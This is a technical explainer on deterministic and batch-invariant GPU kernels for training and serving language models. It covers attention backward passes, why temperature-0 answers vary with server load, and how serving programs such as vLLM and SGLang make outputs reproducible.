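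The gains from DASH also depended on the workload. In Achanta's tests, DASH was about 5% faster than deterministic FlashAttention-3 on a standard grid of shapes where every head has its own keys and values, but about 2% slower on eight shapes taken from models. Achanta also had to fix a one-line bug in how DASH handled the causal mask. Without the fix, DASH's gradients at head size 64 had 15 to 60 times the error of every other kernel. A bit-for-bit check can miss a bug like this because a deterministic kernel produces the same wrong result on every run.

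### A sum that doesn't depend on order

FoldAttention, published in September 2026, avoids the waiting altogether. It rounds every contribution to a whole number of steps on a common grid before adding it. Integer addition is exact unless the total overflows, so the SMs can add in any order and get the same bits. NVIDIA's `gpu_to_gpu` sums don't depend on the order either. They sort numbers into bins by size, whereas FoldAttention needs only one grid for each sum.

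The kernel must choose the grid before any SM starts adding. Let $g_c$ be the contribution from block $c$, and let $B$ be a number that the contributions' absolute values cannot exceed in total. The kernel picks a scale $\alpha$, rounds, adds and scales back:

$$\alpha = 2^{\,b-\lceil \log_2 B \rceil}, \qquad \hat{g}_c = \mathrm{round}(\alpha\, g_c), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c \hat{g}_c.$$

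The parameter $b$ controls how fine the grid is. For example, if the contributions are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, with $B = 101.2$ and $b = 10$, then $\log_2 B$ rounds up to 7 and $\alpha$ is 8, so the grid has steps of one eighth. The 100 becomes 800, and each 0.4 becomes 3.2, which rounds to 3. The total is 809 in every order, and dividing by 8 gives 101.125. The exact answer is 101.2, and the error comes entirely from rounding the contributions. For dQ, the real kernel uses $b = 30$, which makes the grid about a million times finer, and the total still fits in a 32-bit integer.

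Before the total is known, a kernel can compute a safe limit on it with little work. Achanta derives one from the largest entries among the keys and values and the largest incoming gradients. Finding a maximum involves no rounding and gives the same answer in any order, so every SM uses the same grid. The scaling adds almost no computation because the kernel builds it into an exponential that softmax already needs.

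No SM waits for its turn, so each can take the next available tile. Achanta reversed the order of all the work and got bitwise identical results. Many current models share each set of keys and values among several query heads. In these models, dK and dV may also need sums across SMs, and the kernel can use integer grids for those sums too.

On eight model shapes, FoldAttention's deterministic backward pass was on average 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel and 1.23 times as fast as the fastest deterministic one. On the grid of shapes where every head has its own keys and values, it was about 3% slower than the fastest nondeterministic kernel. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of determinism, because the kernels differ in many other ways. Achanta tested the additions alone by putting ordinary floating-point atomics for dQ into FoldAttention's kernel, which made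 it 1.0% faster on average over 32 shapes.

Achanta trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters from scratch, for 2,000 steps of 16,000 tokens each. With FoldAttention, the time per step was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three FoldAttention runs ended with identical weights, and their validation loss of 3.946 was within the range of 3.939 to 3.951 from other kernels.

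The kernel runs only on Hopper GPUs, and the tests used a single H100, so they don't cover sums across GPUs. Its fixed grid also represents very small numbers coarsely. Achanta compared gradients from three layers at two points in training, and the overall error of dQ was almost identical to FlashAttention-3's. But in one of the six comparisons, the 2% of entries that were at least a million times smaller than the largest had a median error of 46%, compared with 0.5% for FlashAttention-3. FoldAttention was more accurate for such entries in some of the other comparisons, and there was no sign of harm in the training run.

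### When atomics are slower

A deterministic kernel doesn't always lose speed by avoiding atomics. TurboPairFormer, from October 2026, is an attention kernel for training models like AlphaFold3, which predict the structures of proteins and other molecules. These models use triangular attention, which runs attention separately on many slices of the data and adds the same table of numbers, the pair bias, to the scores in every slice. The gradient of the pair bias is therefore a sum over all the slices, and the kernel has to combine both this gradient and dQ across blocks of threads.

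For both gradients, TurboPairFormer uses separate buffers and a second kernel that adds their contents in a fixed order. Ran and colleagues replaced these ordered sums with atomics, separately and together, and changed nothing else in the kernel. The table shows the resulting change in backward pass time on an H100 for three input sizes.

| Sum that used atomics | Head size 16 | Head size 32 |
|---|---|---|
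| dQ, one number at a time | 0.3% less to 1.9% more time | 18.9–21.5% more time |
| dQ, a whole tile at a time | 5.2–7.2% less time | 4.2–8.3% more time |
| Pair bias | 7.3–8.0% less time | 2.8–4.1% less time |
| Pair bias, and dQ a whole tile at a time | 11.0–13.7% less time | 1.3% less to 2.2% more time |

At head size 32, both ways of adding dQ atomically were slower than the deterministic method. When numbers were added one at a time, the GPU's shared cache was the bottleneck. At the largest input size, it received 99 million separate add requests, while the deterministic version read all its stored contributions once, in 0.63 milliseconds. Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw an extreme form of the same effect when they made every thread add to a single cell.

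Ran and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the slowdown from determinism. The buffers hold 16-bit numbers, which a second kernel adds in 32-bit precision, whereas the atomics add 32-bit numbers directly. The deterministic version therefore moves less data per contribution but rounds more. The extra rounding changed dQ by about 0.3%, roughly a hundred times as much as a change in the order of 32-bit additions. Achanta's 1.0% is better evidence of how much a fixed result alone slows the computation, although that comparison also mixes number formats, in this case integers and floating-point numbers.

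The buffers also take a lot of memory. At head size 32 and the largest input, the contributions to dQ fill 1.69 GiB, compared with 288 MiB for a single 32-bit buffer shared by all the blocks. The memory for these contributions grows with the cube of the input size. Ran and colleagues also tried giving each block whole slices so that it could add up dQ alone. This avoids the buffers but leaves far fewer blocks to keep the GPU busy, and the backward pass took 23% to 96% longer.

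TurboPairFormer returned identical gradients in all 600 test cases, each repeated five times. Three of the seven other implementations that Ran and colleagues tested passed none. These tests covered single calls of the attention kernel, not a whole training run. In full training on 16 H100s, TurboPairFormer and a companion set of kernels needed less GPU time per step than any of the seven alternatives, but as with FoldAttention, much of that lead must come from general improvements.

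### Sparse attention and mixtures of experts in DeepSeek-V4

Large recent models contain other operations that also need deterministic kernels. In its technical report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) describes such kernels for three parts of the backward pass. The larger of the two models has 1.6 trillion parameters, so these kernels have run at a far larger scale than the ones in Achanta's test.

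DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention in many of its layers, where each query uses only a few selected earlier keys and values. An ordinary sparse kernel runs over the queries, so each block can finish dQ for its own queries. But queries in many blocks may have selected the same key, and those blocks all need to add to its gradient, so the order of addition matters for the key's gradient rather than for dQ. DeepSeek gives each SM its own buffer for these gradients and adds the buffers in a fixed order at the end.

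The kernels in *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) avoid atomics in another way. They run over the keys, as FlashAttention does. They first have to turn the list of selected keys for each query into a list of queries for each group of keys, and then compute dQ in a separate pass. Storing the selection for this takes 1 GiB of memory for a text of 128,000 tokens.

Mixture-of-experts layers cause a different problem. Such a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, often on other GPUs. In the backward pass, SMs on several GPUs send data to the same buffer on a receiving GPU, and the position of each piece of data depends on the order of arrival. A kernel that adds the buffer's contents from start to finish may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, even without atomic floating-point addition. DeepSeek prevents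 this by fixing the order of the tokens on each sending GPU in advance and giving each sender its own part of the buffer.

The remaining case is a matrix multiplication in the connections that carry information between layers. Its output is only 24 numbers wide, so DeepSeek keeps split-K for very small batches and has a later kernel add the partial sums in a fixed order.

DeepSeek describes the performance overhead of its deterministic and batch-invariant kernels as minimal but gives no figure for the backward pass. It chose to use them for very large models, which suggests that the slowdown was acceptable, though that is weaker evidence than a measurement.

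### From one kernel to a whole training step

A slower attention kernel delays only part of a training step. Suppose the backward pass of attention takes a share $f$ of the step when it uses atomics, and the deterministic version takes $k$ times as long. The step then takes $1 + f(k-1)$ times as long as before, and the throughput loss is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + f(k-1)}.$$

For example, suppose a training step takes 1,000 milliseconds, of which attention's backward pass uses 200. In the worst case that *DASH* reports, the kernel loses 37.9% of its throughput, so the backward pass takes 322 milliseconds instead. The whole step then takes 1,122 milliseconds, which reduces training throughput by 10.9%. The table repeats the calculation for other kernels and other shares of the step.

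| Deterministic kernel | Loss on the kernel alone | Loss on the step, $f$ = 10% | $f$ = 20% | $f$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3, worst case in DASH | 37.9% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 19.6% |
| FlashAttention-3, 24% longer | 19.4% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| FlashAttention-4, 19% longer | 16.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| FoldAttention, 1% longer | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The attention kernel's share of the running time depends mainly on the length of the texts, because doubling the length quadruples the table of scores but only doubles most of the other work. *DASH* gives a rough idea of realistic shares. Its schedules speed up the attention kernel by at most 1.28 times and a whole transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats many times, by about 5% on average. If the kernel gained the full 1.28 times, it must have taken about 22% of the block's time before the change.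 A smaller gain would imply a larger share. For three language models with texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the block became 2% to 10% faster, and *DASH* reports similar gains when training on thousands of GPUs.

Achanta's whole-model result fits the last row of the table, since a kernel that loses 1% of its speed should hardly affect the training step, and the measured difference was at most 0.5%. For ordinary language models on one GPU, then, attention need not make deterministic training much slower if the trainer uses a recent kernel.

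Whole systems can still lose much more speed. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that deterministic kernels made training steps 13.2% to 77.4% longer. Donaghy and colleagues, who also fixed the order of sums across GPUs, used only about 5% of their GPUs' peak arithmetic speed. FlashAttention-3's worst measured penalty cannot explain a 77.4% increase, because it would add only 61% even if attention's backward pass took up the entire step. The rest must come from a slower attention kernel or from deterministic versions of other operations, such as matrix multiplications, that were slower than necessary.

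## Why can the same prompt give different answers when every kernel is deterministic?

Training needs several kernels that are hard to make deterministic, but running a finished language model normally needs none of them. Even so, the same prompt often gets different answers from the same service. Some of this variation is intended, because the software usually draws each token at random. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities for the draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. Most services still give varying answers at temperature 0, even though this rule should produce the same answer every time.

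The usual explanation is that concurrent threads finish, and therefore add numbers, in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this way, although its tests varied the batch size and the type and number of GPUs.

Thinking Machines disputed this explanation in September 2025. A thread's finishing time affects the result only if the kernel adds numbers in the order they arrive, as it does with atomic additions. The forward pass of a language model, which computes the scores for the next token, typically contains no atomic additions. A server that processes the same batch twice therefore returns the same bits twice. But the batch is rarely the same, because it depends on how many other people are using the server.

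### How server load changes the bits

Zhao and colleagues' example kernel, which sums rows of four numbers on two SMs, can give different answers for the same row depending on how busy the server is. When the server is busy, the row [100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4] arrives in a batch of four, one SM adds the whole row, and the result is always 100. When it is quiet, the row arrives alone, the two SMs share it, and the result is always 101. Users cannot see how many other requests are on the server, so the answer seems to change at random. Thinking Machines notes that servers running on CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

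A kernel's behaviour depends on the shape of its input, which in prefill depends on the lengths of the prompts as well as the number of requests. Cankaya found that prefill results stopped depending on batch size once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the software then chose the same kernels every time. In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave bitwise identical results.

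Input shape may also explain a result that seems to contradict Cankaya's finding that the content of other requests has no effect. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times at each of several fixed batch sizes, filling the batches with randomly chosen questions, and the token probabilities still varied. If those randomly chosen questions differed in length between runs, the kernels received inputs of different shapes even though the batch size stayed the same.

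### Tests with the batch held fixed

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bitwise identical. This multiplication uses many threads at once, so concurrency alone doesn't make results vary.

A second test multiplied one row of a matrix by another matrix, first alone and then together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference was this large because the test used numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 in sorted order. When the products are added in order, the running total reaches about a billion before most of it cancels out, and neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 64 apart.

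*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a more direct test of how splitting a sum changes the result. For six matrix shapes typical of decode, the researchers split each sum into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 parts, and each choice gave a different output. When the kernel added the parts in a fixed order, repeated runs always agreed.

To see the effect on whole answers, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 shared the same first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

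That experiment doesn't identify the cause by itself, because replacing the kernels would also have removed any atomic additions. In *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, Balusamy and Mohan (2026) separated the two causes using a Llama model with LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that adapt a model to a task without changing its original weights. With atomic additions removed but the other kernels unchanged, none of 4,608 repeated outputs changed at a fixed batch size. When they compared batches of 16, 32 and 64 with a batch of one, 150 of 384 outputs (39%) differed.

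Even a request that is alone on the server can get two different answers. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse the stored keys and values for that part and process only the remaining tokens, which changes the input's shape. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending requests one at a time to two serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM. Without reuse, repeated runs of 80 multi-step tasks matched exactly in all ten configurations, across 277,280 tokens. Turning reuse on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration.

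### Why only near-ties change the answer

Rounding differences affect nearly every step, yet the Feynman texts agreed for 102 tokens. The reason is that a small change in the logits matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

When the logits are equal, increasing their difference by 0.1 raises $p_1$ from 50% to 52.5%. When the first token leads by 7, $p_1$ is about 99.9%, and the same change raises it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Fu and colleagues saw this pattern in four models, where the logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

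At temperature 0, rounding differences change the chosen token only if they shift the top two logits relative to each other by more than the margin between them. *Same Request, Different Answer* gives these margins for one model with weights compressed to four bits, comparing runs with and without reuse of stored keys and values. The table covers positions where both runs had the same preceding text.

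| Leader's margin in logits | Positions | Positions where the token changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

A margin of 1 means the top token is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. Only 4% of positions had a margin below 1, but 61 of the 65 changes occurred at those positions. With 16-bit weights, the typical shift in the margin was about a sixth as large, so fewer tokens changed.

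Exact ties are also fairly common, because models often compute logits in 16-bit formats with few digits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two such formats instead of two batch sizes. Of 100 maths prompts, 59 gave different outputs, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied where the outputs first differed.

Balusamy and Mohan traced one such case in a word problem about marshmallows. In one run, the tokens "There" and "Each" both had a logit of 21.75 at the 36th position. The model continued with "There" and reached the correct answer, 7. With the KV cache from another run, the logit for "There" was 21.625, so the model continued with "Each", did not subtract three dropped marshmallows and answered 8. The model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which 21.625 and 21.75 are neighbouring numbers, so the logit had changed by the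 smallest possible amount. In a further test, changing one intermediate number by about 0.0000001 caused the same switch. The differences between the original runs came from atomic additions, but a change in batch size can also switch the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens.

### How long two answers agree

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens match before outputs differ on a working server. They ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them at six requests per second and let the server form batches as usual. Every output was 512 tokens long. In the 80 requests they plot, the two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some pairs matched completely.

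For most requests, almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so once the outputs differ, the model is no longer continuing the same text. The measurement somewhat exaggerates the change in content because it compares tokens position by position. One extra word shifts everything after it, so identical wording can count as different.

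Long answers are much more likely to differ between runs than short ones. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would come out the same about 90% of the time, but a 2,000-token answer only about 14% of the time. This especially affects reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### Where thread timing still matters

The older explanation still holds for much of training, where kernels often use atomic additions to compute gradients. In Achanta's tests, the nondeterministic kernels for attention's backward pass reproduced their output bit for bit on at most 8% of input shapes. Cankaya notes that some kernels for the gradients of normalising steps also use atomics.

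Some kernels used to run models are also nondeterministic. Besides the kernel for compressed weights that Cankaya identified, Balusamy and Mohan found atomic additions in the LoRA kernel of vLLM, a widely used serving program. A LoRA adapter uses two multiplications. In their tests, the output of one was only 16 or 32 numbers wide, which makes too few tiles to keep a GPU busy, so vLLM splits the sums and combines the parts atomically. When they repeated requests one at a time at temperature 0, 17% of outputs changed on maths problems and 15% on programming tasks. Adding the parts in a fixed order eliminated these changes and made requests take only 1.7% longer on average.

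The same kernel's results also depend on batch size. By default, it splits each sum into 64 parts when the input has fewer than 128 rows and into 8 otherwise. Fixing the order of addition makes its results repeatable for a given batch, but they can still change when the server gets busier and batches more requests together.

### Why reinforcement learning needs matching results

Much of the interest in fixing this comes from reinforcement learning of language models, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training step makes the tokens in good answers more likely. For speed, engineers usually generate the answers with one program, the sampler, and compute the gradients with another, the trainer. Both use the same weights but different kernels and batch sizes, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

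This biases the training. Let $p_v$ be the trainer's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ the sampler's. The training step adds up the gradients of $\log p_v$, weighted by how good each answer was. If all tokens were equally good, these gradients should cancel on average, and they do when the sampler uses the trainer's probabilities:

$$\sum_v p_v \nabla \log p_v = \nabla \sum_v p_v = 0.$$

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. But the tokens appear with probabilities $q_v$, and $\sum_v q_v \nabla \log p_v$ is generally not zero, so training pushes the model in a direction unrelated to which tokens were better. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out a second problem: the best weights for the trainer may not be the best for the sampler, which is the kind of program that serves users.

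Small numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with a sampler that matches the trainer bit for bit. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with the matching sampler it kept rising and reached 0.753. To match bit for bit, the sampler and trainer need the same kernels. Those kernels must be batch-invariant, not just deterministic from run to run, because the sampler and trainer process batches of different sizes.

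The trainer can also correct for disagreement with the sampler by using importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by $p_v/q_v$. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed when the two disagreed without this correction, but training went smoothly with either importance weighting or an exact match.

Even when their kernels match, the sampler and trainer can disagree because they use different weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) explains that many systems save time by letting the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer updates its own. The gap caused by different kernels stays roughly constant during training, but the gap caused by old weights grows with each update until the sampler receives the new ones.

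## How are batch-invariant kernels built?

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Many kernels already meet this requirement, such as those for activation functions, which turn each number into one new number and so have no order of addition that could vary. According to Thinking Machines, only three operations in a language model's forward pass contain reductions: a normalising step called RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

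The order of additions may still depend on the request itself. A kernel can add a row of 8,192 numbers in a different order from a row of 4,096, because row width is set by the model and doesn't change with server load.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady scale. For each token the model holds a row of $n$ numbers. RMSNorm divides each of them by the root mean square of the row and multiplies it by a learned weight $w_i$:

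$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The only reduction is the sum of squares, and if one block of threads does the whole sum for a row, the other rows can't affect the result. An earlier version of vLLM contains such a kernel. Each block takes one row, reads it 1,024 numbers at a time and adds the squares to a 32-bit running total. When there are more rows than SMs, the SMs work through them in turn, which doesn't change any row's sum.

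A decode step with eight requests has eight rows, so assigning one SM to each row leaves 124 of an H100's 132 SMs idle. An ordinary kernel might split each row among several SMs, as Zhao and colleagues' four-number kernel does, but that would change the bits of the result. The batch-invariant kernel leaves the extra SMs idle, which Thinking Machines considers acceptable because a kernel with so little input finishes quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every row the same way at every batch size, which helps small batches but makes large ones combine partial sums for no benefit.

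### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication can also keep each sum inside one block of threads, which adds up the products from first to last. For bfloat16 numbers, the same version of vLLM uses 128-by-128 tiles. For each number in the tile, the block processes 64 products at a time and adds them to a 32-bit running total. A tile may run on different SMs depending on the batch, but the order of its additions stays the same.

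This again leaves SMs idle when there are few tiles. The 1,024 by 1,024 output has 64 tiles, so 68 SMs would be idle on a GPU with 132. If each number in the output is a sum of 4,096 products, an ordinary library can use split-K to cut every sum into two halves of 2,048 products, which makes 128 pieces of work and keeps 97% of the SMs busy. If the batch grows from 1,024 rows to 4,096, the output has 256 tiles and the library doesn't need to split the sums. The numbers in the same row are then computed as two separately rounded halves in the small batch but as one continuous sum in the large one. A batch-invariant kernel must do without the split in both cases.

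This problem is smaller for language models than the example suggests. The output has one row per token in the batch, so it may have few rows, but its columns come from the weight matrix, which is usually wide. Even a single token produces 128 tiles when the weight matrix has 16,384 columns, though only 32 when it has 4,096.

vLLM's kernel for LoRA adapters still splits each sum because the adapters are so narrow. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains that, in batch-invariant mode, the kernel now makes 8 parts at every batch size and adds them in a fixed order. Split-K can therefore be batch-invariant if the number of parts never depends on the batch. Stream-K is a worse fit because it relies on uneven splits to balance the load between SMs.

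A second difficulty comes from tensor cores, the circuits in each SM that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. They have instructions for several block sizes, and each may add its products in a different internal order. Using an instruction built for 256 rows on a batch of 32 wastes most of the work, so ordinary libraries switch to a smaller one. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all. Any of these switches can change the bits of the result. The batch-invariant kernel uses the same instruction for every batch size and fills the empty rows with padding, so with 128-row tiles and one token, 127 rows are padding.

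Thinking Machines' simplest solution is to compile one configuration, with one tile size and one instruction, and use it for all shapes. This is stricter than necessary, since two configurations may add in the same order, but it is hard to know which ones do. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the 18 tuned configurations for the mixture-of-experts layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the single one that SGLang, another open-source serving program, uses in its deterministic mode. All 18 gave the same bits. In an attention kernel with a head size of 64, however, two tile widths gave different results for 31 of 32 token probabilities. Developers can't tell from the source code which configurations will agree, so they have to test them. vLLM now lets tile sizes vary with the batch size in some layers on recent NVIDIA GPUs, presumably because the sizes in its tuned table give the same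 bits.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek wanted pre-training, later training stages and serving to produce the same bits. It found that the standard matrix library, cuBLAS, could not provide batch invariance, and replaced it everywhere with its own open-source library, DeepGEMM. It also stopped using split-K in most cases, and reports that other optimisations made its kernels at least as fast as ordinary split-K in most of the important cases.

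Fixing the order of addition isn't always enough to make a kernel batch-invariant. Some models use 8-bit numbers, so the software must scale their inputs to fit the format's narrow range. If it computes one scale for the whole batch, a large number in one user's request changes the rounding in everyone else's. Xin and colleagues note that batch-invariant serving in such formats needs a separate scale for each token, or scales fixed in advance.

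### Attention

In attention, the length of the text adds another long sum, which the kernel computes by going through the keys and values in blocks. For each block $b$, it finds the largest score $m_b$ and computes two totals, where $s_j$ is the score of key $j$ and $v_j$ its value:

$$\ell_b = \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}, \qquad o_b = \sum_{j \in b} e^{s_j - m_b}\, v_j.$$

With $m$ as the largest of all the $m_b$, the output is

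$$o = \frac{\sum_b e^{m_b - m}\, o_b}{\sum_b e^{m_b - m}\, \ell_b}.$$

Every total and every rescaling involves rounding, so the boundaries between blocks need to fall in the same places each time.

The KV cache can change how an attention kernel divides keys into blocks. Suppose the kernel uses blocks of 32 keys, and a request has 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. Some kernels process the cached and new keys separately, so the 80 cached keys make blocks of 32, 32 and 16, and the 48 new ones make blocks of 32 and 16. Processing all 128 tokens at once would have produced four blocks of 32 instead of these five blocks. Thinking Machines fixes this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel always processes one continuous list and divides it in the same way.

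#### Why prefill and decode must agree

Token 1,000 of a text attends to the same 1,000 keys however the server processes it. In decode, 999 of the keys are already in the cache and the kernel gets one query. In prefill, the cache may be empty and the kernel gets 1,000 queries at once. The kernel must produce the same sum for token 1,000 in both cases, because the server may use either method for the same token.

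A server that runs out of memory may delete a request's cached keys and values and recompute them later. Tokens first processed one at a time in decode then go through prefill together with the prompt. If their keys and values change in the last digit, everything the model generates afterwards can change too. Speculative decoding has a similar effect, because a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one step, so the kernel gets several queries instead of the one it would get in ordinary decode. In reinforcement learning, the sampler generates an answer by decode, while the trainer processes the finished text all at once.

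#### Fixing the size of each split

Decode also gives the GPU little to do in parallel. Each request has one query, so a model with eight sets of keys and values per layer has only eight independent pieces of attention work per request. If each piece runs on one SM and the text is long, eight SMs work for a long time while the others sit idle. Ordinary kernels therefore use split-KV, which divides the keys among several SMs, with as many splits as it takes to keep the GPU busy. With 1,000 keys and four splits, each SM gets 250 keys. On a busier server, two splits of 500 might be enough, which would change the bits of the result.

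If the kernel always used four splits, the way it groups keys would no longer depend on how many other requests there are, but would still depend on how many tokens of the same text it processes together. For example, if token 1,000 is part of a 1,200-token prefill, each split contains 300 keys. Token 1,000 can't use the keys of later tokens, so it uses all of the first three splits and 100 keys of the fourth. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the splits rather than their number. The table shows how each rule groups the 1,000 keys for this token.

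| Rule | Token 1,000 in decode | Token 1,000 in a 1,200-token prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Always four splits | 250 + 250 + 250 + 250 | 300 + 300 + 300 + 100 |
| Always 256 keys per split | 256 + 256 + 256 + 232 | 256 + 256 + 256 + 232 |

With a fixed split size, the number of splits grows with the text, from 4 for 1,000 keys to 391 for 100,000, so a long text can still occupy the whole GPU. The splits may not divide evenly among the SMs, but every token's keys stay in the same groups.

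#### DeepSeek-V4's two decode kernels

DeepSeek uses a pair of kernels instead. The first gives each text to a single SM, which adds from beginning to end. This works well as long as every SM has a text. But if a GPU with 132 SMs has 140 texts of equal length, the first 132 run together in what programmers call a wave, and the other 8 need a second wave that leaves 124 SMs idle. The job then takes twice as long as it would with 132 texts.

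The second kernel handles this last, partly filled wave. It spreads each text over several SMs, which exchange partial results directly through their fast memory. DeepSeek designed the kernel to add numbers in the same order as the first, so a text gets the same bits whichever kernel processes it. DeepSeek describes the remaining overhead as negligible.

Its technical report doesn't describe the shared order, but Zhao and colleagues' four-number row illustrates how two such kernels can add in the same order. Two SMs working together compute (a + b) + (c + d). A single SM can do the same if it sums each half separately and then adds the two sums, instead of adding from left to right. Both then return 101 for the row [100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4].

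### From kernels to a working server

Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, a request gets different bits when the serving program switches between kernels according to the batch. Xin and colleagues found several places where ordinary software makes such choices. FlashAttention-3 sets both its number of splits and its tile width according to the batch, and mixture-of-experts layers use the row of a tuned table closest to the current number of tokens.

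SGLang's deterministic mode and vLLM's batch-invariant mode mostly solve this by allowing only one conservative choice for each operation. The table shows the choices Xin and colleagues list for the versions they tested. Triton, named in the table, is a language for writing GPU kernels.

| Operation | Ordinary software | SGLang, deterministic mode | vLLM, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (FlashAttention-3) | Number of splits depends on the whole batch | One split | One split |
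| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS picks a kernel by shape | DeepGEMM | A Triton kernel for linear layers; cuBLAS without split-K |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Tuned table, nearest number of tokens | One fixed configuration | One fixed configuration |
| RMSNorm, averages, log-softmax | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |

Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps more of the fast kernels. It treats the program's kernel-selection code as a graph leading from inputs, such as the number of tokens in the batch, to the chosen kernels. It then looks for the smallest set of values to freeze so that the batch cannot affect which kernels are chosen. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nine frozen values were enough, three each for attention, mixture-of-experts layers and sums across GPUs. An operator can tune these values for the expected traffic but must not change them while the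 server is running. To repeat a request, an auditor needs these values as well as the model.

#### Chunked prefill, prefix caching and CUDA graphs

Servers use several other techniques that change how work reaches the kernels. LMSYS's September 2025 post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang's developers adapted these techniques to Thinking Machines' kernels.

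Chunked prefill divides long prompts into pieces so that one long prompt doesn't delay token generation for other requests. Suppose two prompts have 6,000 tokens each, a chunk can hold 8,192 tokens, and attention uses splits of 2,048. Each prompt then has splits of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. Ordinary software would fill the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt's middle split after 144 tokens, at a point that depends on the first prompt's length. SGLang now cuts only at multiples of the split size, so the first chunk takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt, and the whole middle split goes into the next chunk.

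Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values when prompts begin with the same text. It keeps results bitwise identical only if the stored numbers equal those a fresh computation would give, which requires consistent blocks, fixed splits and agreement between prefill and decode. According to SGLang's documentation, its deterministic mode supports prefix caching with FlashAttention-3 and Triton kernels but not with FlashInfer, another family of attention kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025) listed prefix caching as a "nice to have" among the remaining work on vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

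CUDA graphs record a series of kernel launches and replay it with one command, without changing the arithmetic. LMSYS kept the graphs because deterministic serving was nearly three times slower without them.

#### A random draw that repeats

Users who set the temperature above 0 want random answers, but an auditor still needs to reproduce them. PyTorch's usual sampling function doesn't give repeatable draws when the batch changes, even if the logits match. SGLang replaced it with a function that gives each request its own seed. For each token in the vocabulary, a hash function turns the seed into a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. The program converts this into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, adds it to the logit $z_i$ divided by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

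$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} - \ln(-\ln u_i) \right).$$

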